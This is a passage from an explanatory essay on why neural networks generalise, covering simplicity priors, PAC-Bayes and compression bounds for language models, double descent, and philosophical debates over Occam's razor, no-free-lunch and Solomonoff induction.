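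A rough calculation shows why this isn't enough. A factor of 10^25 is about 2^83, while the number of functions grows by about 2^128 from the simplest level to the most complex. If the weight falls evenly across the 128 bits, each extra bit lowers a function's weight by 36% but doubles the number of functions, so each level has more total weight than the one before.

Suppose the target has 40 bits and the learner sees 64 labels. If we treat the wrong functions as random and ignore near-copies of the target, each wrong function has a 2^(−64) probability of matching all 64 labels by luck.

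| Weight lost with each extra bit | Share of total weight on functions up to 40 bits | Weight of the target against all lucky fits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 130,000 to 1 in favour |
| 36% | 1 in 2 billion | about 550 to 1 against |
| none (uniform learner) | 1 in 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^19 to 1 against |

A loss of 50% per bit roughly matches the σ_w = 1 prior, and a loss of 36% represents σ_w = 8. More data can make up for a weaker preference for simplicity. With 80 labels instead of 64, the functions that fit by chance would have 1/65,536 of their previous weight, and the target would outweigh them in the second row too.

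### From the prior to the trained network

These calculations assume that training picks each function that fits the training data with probability proportional to its prior weight. Gradient-based training doesn't work this way, so it could in principle favour quite different functions.

Mingard and colleagues tested the assumption by predicting how complex the trained networks' functions would be. For each complexity K, they multiplied P(K) by (1 − ε)^m, the probability that a function with error ε fits m random examples. They averaged this second factor over the five most accurate functions at that complexity. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks for both values of σ_w and for several targets and training set sizes. The approximation is crude, but using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference to the predictions.

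Both kinds of network were trained with the same algorithm, so the match suggests that most of the difference between them comes from the prior. The experiment mainly shows what happens when the preference for simple functions weakens, because it could not be made much stronger than at σ_w = 1.

### A bound without the size of the class

The PAC bound depends on the number of functions in the class, so it says nothing useful about a network that can express all 2^128 of them. The bound with prior weights is better, but it covers one function at a time. Mingard and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound that counts all the fitting functions together. Let P(S) be the total prior weight of the functions that fit the training sample S. For a network, this is the probability that random weights already give every training example the right label. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, a learner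 that picks among the fitting functions in proportion to their prior weight has an expected error on fresh draws of at most

1 − exp(−(ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1)).

Suppose one random network in a million fits 100 training examples, so P(S) = 10^(−6). A function with an error above 20% fits such a sample with a probability of at most 0.8^100, so on average these functions contribute at most 2 × 10^(−10) to P(S). By Markov's inequality, they contribute more than 100 times this amount in at most 1% of samples. With 99% confidence, they therefore contribute at most 2 × 10^(−8), or 2% of P(S). A learner that picks functions in proportion to their weights will rarely choose one with an error above 20%.

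The formula gives these limits for m = 100 and δ = 0.01:

| Prior weight of the functions that fit | Limit on error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 16% |
| 1 in a million | 21% |
| 1 in 10^12 | 32% |
| 1 in 2^100 (all functions equally likely) | 55% |

ln(1/P(S)) replaces ln|H|, the log of the class size. The two are equal if all functions in the class have equal weight and only one fits. If many fit, or if the ones that fit have high prior weight, ln(1/P(S)) is smaller. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe a similar idea in terms of guessing. A learner that draws random networks until one fits needs 1/P(S) draws on average, so it behaves as if its class had about that many functions, however many the network can express.

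P(S) is hard to measure when it is small. For the five-bit networks, Mingard and colleagues counted how many of 10^8 random networks fitted the sample. If none did, they used 10^(−8) as the estimate of P(S), which makes the plotted bound too low. The bound is also weak because there are only 16 training examples. At δ = 0.01, it would be 42% even if every random network fitted the data. The guarantee is for a learner that samples from the prior, so it applies to ordinary training only to the extent that training picks functions in similar proportions.

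### Digits and photographs

Mingard and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photographs. They trained networks with layers of 200 units on 1,000 digits or 5,000 photographs until the networks classified every training example correctly. As with simple Boolean targets, test error rose with σ_w and with the number of layers, both of which push a tanh network further into the chaotic regime.

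LZ complexity doesn't apply to functions on images, so the researchers measured complexity with the critical sample ratio, the share of images near which the network's answer changes. By this measure, random networks with σ_w = 2 were much more likely to compute complex functions than those with σ_w = 1. They then made the target more complex by replacing a quarter or half of the digits' training labels with random ones. As in the Boolean experiment, this shrank the advantage of the networks with a stronger preference for simplicity.

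The image results are consistent with the explanation but test it less directly. The researchers couldn't predict the outcome of training because there are far too many functions to calculate how well those at each complexity fit the data. They note that nobody has compared complexity measures on these datasets as they did for Boolean functions. The networks were also much simpler than the best image classifiers, and the training sets were small.

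A preference for simple functions helps only if the true labels follow a fairly simple rule. There is some evidence that images have more structure than their raw size suggests. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, but Mingard and colleagues cite an estimate of about 15 effective dimensions. For CIFAR-10, the estimate is about 35 out of 3,072.

### Double descent

Large models often show double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as parameters are added. Belkin and colleagues made the pattern widely known in 2019.

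Linear regression shows how a model can generalise without a cap on its complexity. Suppose there are 100 examples and p independent predictors, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If p is below 100, there is usually one best fit. If p is above 100, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and a common rule is to choose the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. By a standard result, noise with variance 1 adds p/(99 − p) to the average squared error on new examples when p is below 99, and 100/(p − 101) when p is above 101.

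| Predictors | Error due to noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With about 100 predictors, there are very few ways to fit the noise, and the fit often needs huge coefficients. With 1,000 predictors, the model can fit the noise using many small coefficients, whose effects on a new example largely cancel out. However, the smallest coefficients that fit the data also capture only part of the true pattern. Whether the second descent brings the error below its first minimum depends on the data.

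Extra parameters help here because the learner has a rule for choosing among perfect fits, and a larger model contains better fits for it to choose. The uniform learner has no such rule, so raising K_M only gives it more fits that generalise badly, and its error has no second descent.

Mingard and colleagues point out that double descent also occurs outside gradient-based training, in kernel methods and Gaussian processes, which predict from measures of similarity between inputs. These methods can also memorise random labels, yet they predict well when trained on real ones, so whatever keeps large models from overfitting is probably not unique to neural networks.

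### How much does the training algorithm contribute?

Many researchers instead attribute generalisation to the training algorithm. For example, on linear problems where a perfect fit exists, stochastic gradient descent provably moves towards the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. This kind of tendency could explain why trained networks predict well, even if most networks that fit the data would predict poorly.

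The opposing view, the volume hypothesis, holds that among all settings of the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up most of the volume, so training is likely to end in one of them. Earlier tests of this hypothesis reached different conclusions. Peleg and Hein (2024) used at most 32 training examples, drew random weights until a network fitted them, and found that such networks predicted worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the volumes for much larger training sets, using methods from physics, and found that typical fits were often as good as trained networks.

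Pakman and colleagues studied the range in between, using image classifiers with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, trained on up to 600 images. Random networks almost never fit that many images, so finding fits by guessing would take too long. Instead, they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and tends to avoid levels of accuracy it has already visited often. They used the record of visits to estimate how many networks fit the training set at each level of test accuracy. The table compares the most common test accuracy among perfect fits with the result of gradient descent, for the smallest network on MNIST.

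| Training images | Typical perfect fit | Gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 17 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 14 points |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so a typical perfect fit generalises somewhat even with 30 images. This part of the performance doesn't depend on the training algorithm. But gradient descent doubles the accuracy in the first row, so the algorithm matters a great deal when there is little data.

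According to the paper, the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the data grow. Between 30 and 300 images, it shrank in all six combinations of network and dataset. From 300 to 600 images, it shrank in five of six cases for full gradient descent, but grew slightly in three of six for the usual version that works through the data in small batches. At 600 images, full gradient descent was still ahead by between 5 and 14 points, so the results don't show that the advantage disappears.

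These findings limit what we can conclude from the close match between prior and trained networks in the Boolean experiments. A 2021 study by Mingard and others found a similar match on image and text data, but Pakman and colleagues object that its arguments rely on assumptions such as infinitely wide layers. Mingard and colleagues think the prior explains why large networks generalise at all, but they accept that the training algorithm matters for making them better. A gap of 30 points is hard to dismiss as a refinement, although it comes from unusually small training sets and networks whose weights can each take only two values.

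### Small weights and short programs

Training can also favour simple functions by keeping the weights small. Weight decay does this explicitly, and several features of ordinary training have a similar effect. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a link between small weights and short programs for looped transformers whose weights are multiples of a fixed step. Looped transformers apply the same layer repeatedly and can run any computation.

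Let N be the sum of the squared weights, measured in units of the squared step. If the shortest program for a function has K bits, the smallest N of any network that computes it is approximately

K/log₂K

for very large K. The logarithm appears because most of the information lies in which weights are non-zero. Naming the position of one non-zero weight takes roughly log₂N bits, so a network with few of them has a short description. In the other direction, Musat shows how to store a program in the pattern of non-zero weights and have the network run it.

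The formula becomes accurate only for extremely long programs. For a million-bit program, it gives an N of about 50,000, but the construction in the proof would use about 375,000 non-zero weights.

The result leads to an error bound that depends on the size of the weights, not their number. If a network fits m examples perfectly, its error is at most about (N log₂N + C × N)/m, apart from a term for the confidence level. Because the constant C is unknown, the bound doesn't yet give a number for an actual network.

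The theorem describes the smallest possible weights, which training may not find. It also doesn't explain the prior of random networks. Musat considers looped networks of growing size whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. Either almost none of them have small weights, or almost all of them never produce any output. The theorem therefore supports a separate reason why trained networks might favour short programs. It doesn't cover ordinary networks without loops. For these, Ebtekar and colleagues cite a related result by Jacot connecting a network's weights to the size of the smallest circuit for the same function. They say it is unclear whether practical training minimises the relevant measure.

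### When the preference hurts

A strong preference for simple functions can lead a network to rely on a shortcut, such as the background of a photograph, when the correct rule is more complex. The shortcut may work on the training data and on new data of the same kind but fail elsewhere. In 2020, Shah and colleagues demonstrated such failures on artificial datasets and argued that networks can be too biased towards simplicity.

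Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied larger models in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*. They adjusted versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, by smoothing its units or rescaling its layers. They then measured the ratio of the output's sensitivity to coarse features of an image to its sensitivity to fine detail. Smoothing raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42 in one fine-tuned model, which they interpret as a stronger bias towards simple functions.

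The best strength of the preference for simplicity depended on the task. Models with a stronger preference did better on images that differed from the training data, while more complex models were more robust to attacks that alter an image to fool them. The first result seems to conflict with the idea that simplicity makes networks fail on unfamiliar data. The effect may depend on whether the simple features still predict the label in the new setting. Smoothing can also change a model in other ways, so the differences may not come from simplicity alone.

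### Guarantees for language models

For large models, neither the number of possible functions nor P(S) gives a usable bound, but compression can. If a method fixed before training can describe the trained model in L bits, that description has a prior weight of about 2^(−L), and the bound with prior weights applies. This bound can be usable even for a model with billions of parameters, as long as L is small compared with the amount of training data.

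In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues published *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, where "non-vacuous" means that a bound guarantees something better than guessing. In a second paper that year, they treated individual tokens as data points to obtain bounds for larger models. Finzi and colleagues set the record in 2025 for models trained with a compute-optimal balance of size and data. They shortened the model's description by quantisation, rounding each weight to four bits.

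The length of a quantised model's description grows in proportion to its number of parameters. Suppose a model trains on 2 billion tokens and stores each parameter in four bits. Its description takes 0.2 bits per training token if it has 100 million parameters, and 2 bits if it has a billion. For a fixed amount of data, the guarantee therefore gets worse as the model grows, even though larger models usually predict better.

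*Requential Coding* (2026) avoids this problem with a different kind of code, one describing a student model trained on self-generated data. For models of various sizes that each saw 2 billion tokens once, both its bounds and the actual test loss improved with model size. Quantisation gave competitive bounds only for small models trained on a lot of data for their size, even under idealised assumptions that favoured it. Finzi and colleagues had already used a heuristic estimate of the description length to predict that larger models would have better bounds, and the new code makes this result rigorous.

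*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) extends the approach by bounding a model's error using a simpler model that draws on a limited pool of concepts. If the pool contains 1,000 of 100,000 possible concepts and there are a million examples, the main complexity term is about 5% of the maximum loss. The full bound adds the simpler model's error on the data and a penalty for replacing the original model with it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check.

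All these bounds take the trained model as given. They can show that its error on new data won't be much higher than its training error, but they don't explain why training finds a model that both fits the data and compresses well. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly point out that a small class prevents overfitting, but learning theory doesn't guarantee that the class contains a good function. They also consider it unclear whether explanations based on a small class apply to practical networks, since the literature contains both negative and encouraging results.

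## Does this justify preferring simple functions?

The bounds that favour a low cap do not by themselves justify preferring simple functions. They depend on the size of the class, so they are just as good for an equally small class of very complicated functions. Using them to defend Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations, requires a further reason to fill the class with simple functions.

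### Small classes of complicated functions

Mingard and colleagues give the example of seven-bit functions that return 1 on exactly 32 of the 128 inputs. There are about 1.5 × 10^30 of these, roughly one in every 200 million seven-bit functions (they put the factor at about 10^9). A few are simple, such as the function whose outputs are 32 ones followed by 96 zeros. But fewer than 2^90 functions have a description shorter than 90 bits, so more than 99.9% of the functions in this class need at least 90 bits.

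The restriction still helps a learner. Suppose the 100 training inputs include 25 of the target's ones. Seven of the other 28 inputs must then have the label 1, though the restriction doesn't determine which seven. If the learner places these ones at random, it gets 37.5% of the unseen labels wrong on average, compared with 50% without the restriction. These error rates are the same whether the target's ones form a block or are scattered.

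The earlier class of 25 enormously long rules comes from the statistician Cosma Shalizi's note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*. Shalizi adds that an equally sparse random list of rules would do as well, since simple rules help because they are scarce. He also objects that Occam's razor is about finding the truth, while the bounds are about prediction, and a model we know to be false can predict better than the true one. To defend the razor, we would have to explain why choosing the simplest theory that fits leads to the truth more reliably than choosing the one with the fewest letter e's.

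Keinath-Esmail and Louis find the same point in the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". Pearl's analysis needed only a suitably restricted class. Blumer and co-authors built on it in their 1987 paper on Occam algorithms, but their title and some of their remarks suggested a link to Occam's razor as a philosophical principle. Keinath-Esmail and Louis call such remarks "decorative prose", which philosophers may take literally, although specialists know not to. One of Blumer's co-authors later described the same algorithms as searching a "small" class, without mentioning simplicity.

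Domingos distinguished two versions of Occam's razor in a 1999 review, which Mingard and colleagues summarise. According to the first, the simpler of two models with the same training error will predict better. Domingos saw no general reason to believe this and gave many examples of complex models that predict better. According to the second, if two models predict new data equally well, we may prefer the simpler one because it is easier to understand or faster to run. Domingos accepted this version, which needs no support from learning theory.

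### Would an "anti-Occam" learner work as well?

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann took the objection further in 2020. The proof that Occam algorithms learn efficiently depends only on how many functions they consider. Herrmann proposed an "anti-Occam" algorithm that considers the same number of functions but picks the most complex ones. He argued that it would need no more examples than an Occam algorithm, and concluded that the success of Occam algorithms cannot support a preference for simplicity.

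Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that the proof also needs the class to contain a function that fits. An Occam algorithm can always return functions with descriptions up to at least the length of the target's, so its class includes the target, but an anti-Occam algorithm's class might not.

Suppose a 20-bit target function labels 100 training inputs. The 2^40 simplest functions include this target, and with 99% confidence, every one of them that fits all 100 labels has an error of at most 28% on fresh draws. The same bound holds for the 2^40 most complex functions, but it isn't useful there because probably none of them fits. If we treat them as random, each matches all 100 labels with probability 2^(−100), so the chance that at least one does is about one in 10^18.

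Herrmann had anticipated this problem, arguing that since nobody knows the target in advance, even an Occam algorithm must assume that its class contains a function similar enough to the target to fit the data. Keinath-Esmail and Louis answer that an Occam algorithm doesn't need this assumption, whereas other algorithms need either the assumption or special knowledge. For example, if we knew that the target's serial number came from some odd formula, we could learn efficiently by searching only the functions with such numbers. Without such knowledge, we can still reach the target by raising a complexity cap from zero.

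They add that complexity is a convenient scale for this search, but any other whole-number quantity with a lowest value could serve in principle. The advantage of complexity is that few functions are very simple, so the classes searched first are small.

The two sides also disagree about whether anti-Occam algorithms are well defined. If functions can have arbitrarily long descriptions, there is no "most complex" function. We could measure each function's complexity by its shortest description, but finding that description is NP-hard for some classes. Shalizi thinks Herrmann's algorithms are well defined but depend on the description language, as Occam algorithms do.

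Herrmann counts this dependence on language against the razor. Keinath-Esmail and Louis see it as unavoidable, because how easily a learner can find a function depends on how it writes functions down. For example, consider rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. Finding a rule of this form that fits the data is NP-hard. But we can rewrite every such rule as a list of requirements, each met by satisfying any one of at most three conditions, and finding a list of this kind that fits is easy.

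Despite the dispute, Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann on the central point that Occam algorithms give no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. They defend the algorithms only as a practical way to search when little is known about the target.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

No learner is better than any other on every kind of target. The no-free-lunch theorem, developed by David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer in the early 1990s, states that all learners have the same average error on unseen inputs if every possible target counts equally. With two labels, this average is one half.

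For a fixed set of training inputs, each target can be paired with another that has the same labels on those inputs and the opposite labels on all others. The learner gets the same data from both targets, so it makes the same predictions. Each prediction on an unseen input is right for one target and wrong for the other, so the learner's two error rates on unseen inputs add up to 100%. All 2^128 targets on seven-bit inputs form such pairs, so the average error is 50%.

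This holds for a K-learner with any fixed cap, and for one that raises its cap until some function fits. If such a learner predicts a simple target perfectly from 100 labels, it gets every unseen label of the twin wrong. The twin differs from the simple target on the 28 unseen inputs, which are scattered, so it is usually complex.

The added error is tiny when averaged over all the other targets. A learner without randomness returns one function for each of the 2^100 possible sets of training labels, so it can get at most 2^100 of the 2^128 targets exactly right, or one in 268 million. Even at this limit, its average error on all the others is only 50.0000002%. A cap can therefore greatly improve predictions on simple targets while making them only slightly worse than chance on the average complex one.

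The theorem applies only to unseen inputs. On fresh draws, a learner that memorises its data does better than one that only guesses.

### What must be true for a cap to help?

Counting all targets equally is the same as tossing a coin for each of the 128 labels, so no learner can predict the unseen labels better than chance. A cap on complexity can help only if simple targets turn up more often than they would from coin tosses.

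A small departure from coin tossing is enough to justify preferring simple functions. Suppose 1% of the problems a learner faces have a target of at most 40 bits, and the labels in all other problems are coin tosses. The chance that some function of at most 40 bits fits 64 coin tosses is less than one in eight million. If a learner with a 40-bit cap finds a fit, the odds that the target is simple are therefore at least about 85,000 to 1. If only one problem in a million had a simple target, the odds would still be about 8 to 1. If all labels were coin tosses, fewer than one target in 10^26 would be this simple.

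The same calculation works for any equally long list of functions that we choose in advance, even very complicated ones. The learner needs a list on which real targets appear much more often than expected by chance. Whether the simple functions form such a list is a question about the world, and Keinath-Esmail and Louis also arrive at this question: "why is the data that we care about so simple?"

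Ebtekar and colleagues show that the no-free-lunch theorem also applies to the argument that we should prefer simple functions because they have worked well in the past. A series of past problems and their targets is a set of training data, with the next problem as the unseen input. If we weight every possible series equally, we can learn nothing about the next target, even from a thousand simple ones in a row.

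They make the same point about evolution. Suppose each creature in a population follows a fixed rule for responding to inputs and dies as soon as it responds wrongly. If the first generation includes every possible rule in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days have no better chance of surviving the fourth than the original population had of surviving the first. Selection leads to better predictions only if some rules were more common from the start.

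This argument counts equally against expecting the sun to rise tomorrow, so it is not a special objection to preferring simple functions. Mingard and colleagues call knowing absolutely nothing about the data "an extremely odd state of affairs". But the argument does show that the data alone cannot justify the preference a learner starts with.

### Why trade fit for simplicity?

Sterkenburg looks for a justification that doesn't assume the truth is simple. His core argument, published in 2025, has two premises:

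1. To have a guarantee that training error is close to true error, and that the learner finds nearly the best function in its class, we must keep the class simple.
2. We should aim for such guarantees.

So we should keep the class simple. Here "simple" means having a low VC dimension, which is a property of the whole class and not of the individual functions in it. Sterkenburg considers this an advantage, because the VC dimension of a class does not depend on the language we use to describe its functions, while the complexity of a single function does.

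The first premise is a theorem, and the second is the weak point. The simplest class contains a single function, which would leave nothing to learn. How simple the class should be depends on how much data we have and which classes we expect to contain a good function. In deep learning, people generally choose very large classes, so the advice to keep the class simple has little influence there.

In his 2026 paper on regularisation, Sterkenburg extends the argument to classes that are too large for the first guarantee. Getting the weaker guarantees of SRM for such a class requires dividing it into simpler classes and sometimes accepting a worse fit in return for a simpler class. He admits that this premise is not fully proved, because he can't rule out that another method, perhaps cross-validation, provides the guarantees without an explicit trade-off.

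SRM's guarantees are strong only when a good function lies in one of the early classes. Sterkenburg argues that we should still want them because we can gain a lot and lose little. Suppose there are 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, equal weights, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05. Leaving out a constant factor, minimising training error over the largest class gives an error term of 10.1 percentage points. With SRM, the term is 2.9 points if the best function is in the first class, 5.7 if it first appears in the 25th, and 10.4 if it appears only in the last. SRM has the better guarantee for 95 of the 100 classes.

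This is little comfort if the best function is in a late class and 10.1 points was already too much. Sterkenburg therefore adds that the result of SRM itself indicates whether we were lucky:

- If it picks a function from an early class with low training error, we have reason to trust the function.
- If it picks one from an early class with high training error, the early classes probably contain nothing good.
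- If it picks one from a late class, the data must have outweighed a large penalty, which suggests that we put the classes in the wrong order.

In the last two cases, we know to try something else. The strategy is therefore sensible even for someone with no opinion about whether the truth is simple. Sterkenburg limits this conclusion to prediction from a stable source of random data. He makes no claim about methods such as dropout or early stopping, and leaves open what follows from the success of large networks without regularisation.

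### Who chooses the order of the classes?

The philosopher John Norton holds that appeals to simplicity merely stand in for particular facts about a subject. Curve fitting, for example, works if the families of curves scientists try first correspond to the stronger or more probable processes. A 2022 study by Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco seems to support this. They compared SRM with plain minimisation of training error over a simple class and a complex one, and found that SRM had the better bound if the target was in the simple class and the worse bound if it was in the complex one.

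Sterkenburg accepts that the guarantees depend on the order but denies that choosing an order amounts to a claim about the world. He quotes Peter Grünwald's remark that a strategy cannot be true or false, only "clever" or "stupid". Starting with small classes can be clever even if the target is complex, because a small sample is not enough to find a complex target anyway.

This is a good reason for starting with small classes, but not for preferring one small class to another of the same size. If we take any sequence of classes and flip the labels of every function wherever one fixed, irregular string of 128 bits has a 1, each class keeps its size and its VC dimension, so SRM has exactly the same guarantees. But if the first class contained only "always 0" and "always 1", it now contains two irregular functions instead.

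Ebtekar and colleagues give a similar example using arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 18, keeping only remainders after division by 19. We observe f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and want to know f(0). Most people would guess 0, from the rule f(x) = x. But f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits all three observations, and it gives f(0) = 9. The first rule belongs to the class of 361 straight lines, and the second to the class formed by adding x³ − 4x² to each of those lines, so that class also has 361 members.

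Anyone could have proposed the second class before seeing the observations, and learning theory would then have treated the two classes alike. The second class looks like cheating only because it was constructed to fit the observations. Sterkenburg's argument therefore supports a preference for small classes, not for functions that look simple. He says this himself, and adds only that small classes and simple functions often go together, because most measures of complexity classify more functions as complex than as simple.

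### Is there a universal preference for simplicity?

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is the best-known attempt to justify one preference for all problems. It predicts the next bit of a sequence by combining the predictions of all computer programs. A program of L bits starts with a weight of about 2^(−L), which then changes according to how well the program predicts.

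Solomonoff induction is guaranteed to predict almost as well as any predictor with a short program. Suppose a prediction loses one bit if it gave the correct answer a probability of 1/2, two bits if it gave 1/4, and so on. On any sequence, Solomonoff induction then loses at most about L bits more in total than any predictor with a program of L bits. If a program of 100 bits predicts a million labels perfectly, Solomonoff induction loses at most about 100 bits on them, while a predictor that gives every label a probability of 1/2 loses a million.

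Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that this supports Occam's razor. The guarantee requires every program to have some positive weight, but the weights needn't favour short programs in any particular language. Any set of weights also favours short descriptions in some language. For a given finite sequence, changing the language can change the complexity by any amount.

Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, and any computable approximation loses its universal guarantee. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by repeatedly calculating its prediction for the next bit and writing down a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor never does better than chance on this sequence, even though a simple program could predict it perfectly.

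For this reason, Sterkenburg criticises attempts to explain neural networks by a universal preference for simplicity. Mingard and colleagues see their networks as qualitatively similar to Solomonoff induction, because both allow every function but strongly favour simple ones. Sterkenburg accepts that the networks' measured preference for low LZ complexity is interesting and may be significant. But he thinks it means little to treat LZ complexity as a stand-in for a universal measure, because any computable learner counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under a suitable language and time limit. Like every other practical learner, a network has a particular inductive bias, and he thinks researchers should find out which kinds of data suit that bias.

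Ebtekar and colleagues defend the opposite view in their September 2026 paper. They agree that simplicity has no absolute meaning and propose to replace it with accessibility, measured by the length of the shortest instruction that produces something from the information we already have. *Hamlet* is long, but anyone with a copy or an internet connection can retrieve it with a few words. Next year's stock prices are inaccessible because no short instruction retrieves them.

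They then give Solomonoff induction all the information we have, including every known programming language. They prove that another predictor can beat it by more than a fixed number of bits only if that predictor's code contains information about the data that we didn't already have. They also prove that no short program can create such information. We can't know that the method will predict well, but we have no way of finding a substantially better one. They think this is the only known answer to the problem of justifying the first preference.

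The answer doesn't assume that the world is simple, and it makes the choice of language much less arbitrary. But it applies to an ideal learner with unlimited computing time. They acknowledge that any computable learner can do arbitrarily worse than some other computable one, and they regard the evidence that AI systems approximate the ideal learner as preliminary.

The fixed number of bits can also be a problem in small experiments. A seven-bit function has 128 labels, and tossing a coin for each one loses 128 bits in total. A guarantee that allows a loss of 128 bits or more is therefore worthless there, although it would be excellent for a million labels.

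Their title, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, also claims more than the proof shows. A learner restricted to straight lines predicts well whenever a straight line separates the sea bass from the other fish, and we can explain its success without considering all possible programs. The case for universal induction is stronger for general-purpose AI models, which have to cope with problems nobody had in mind when choosing their inductive bias.
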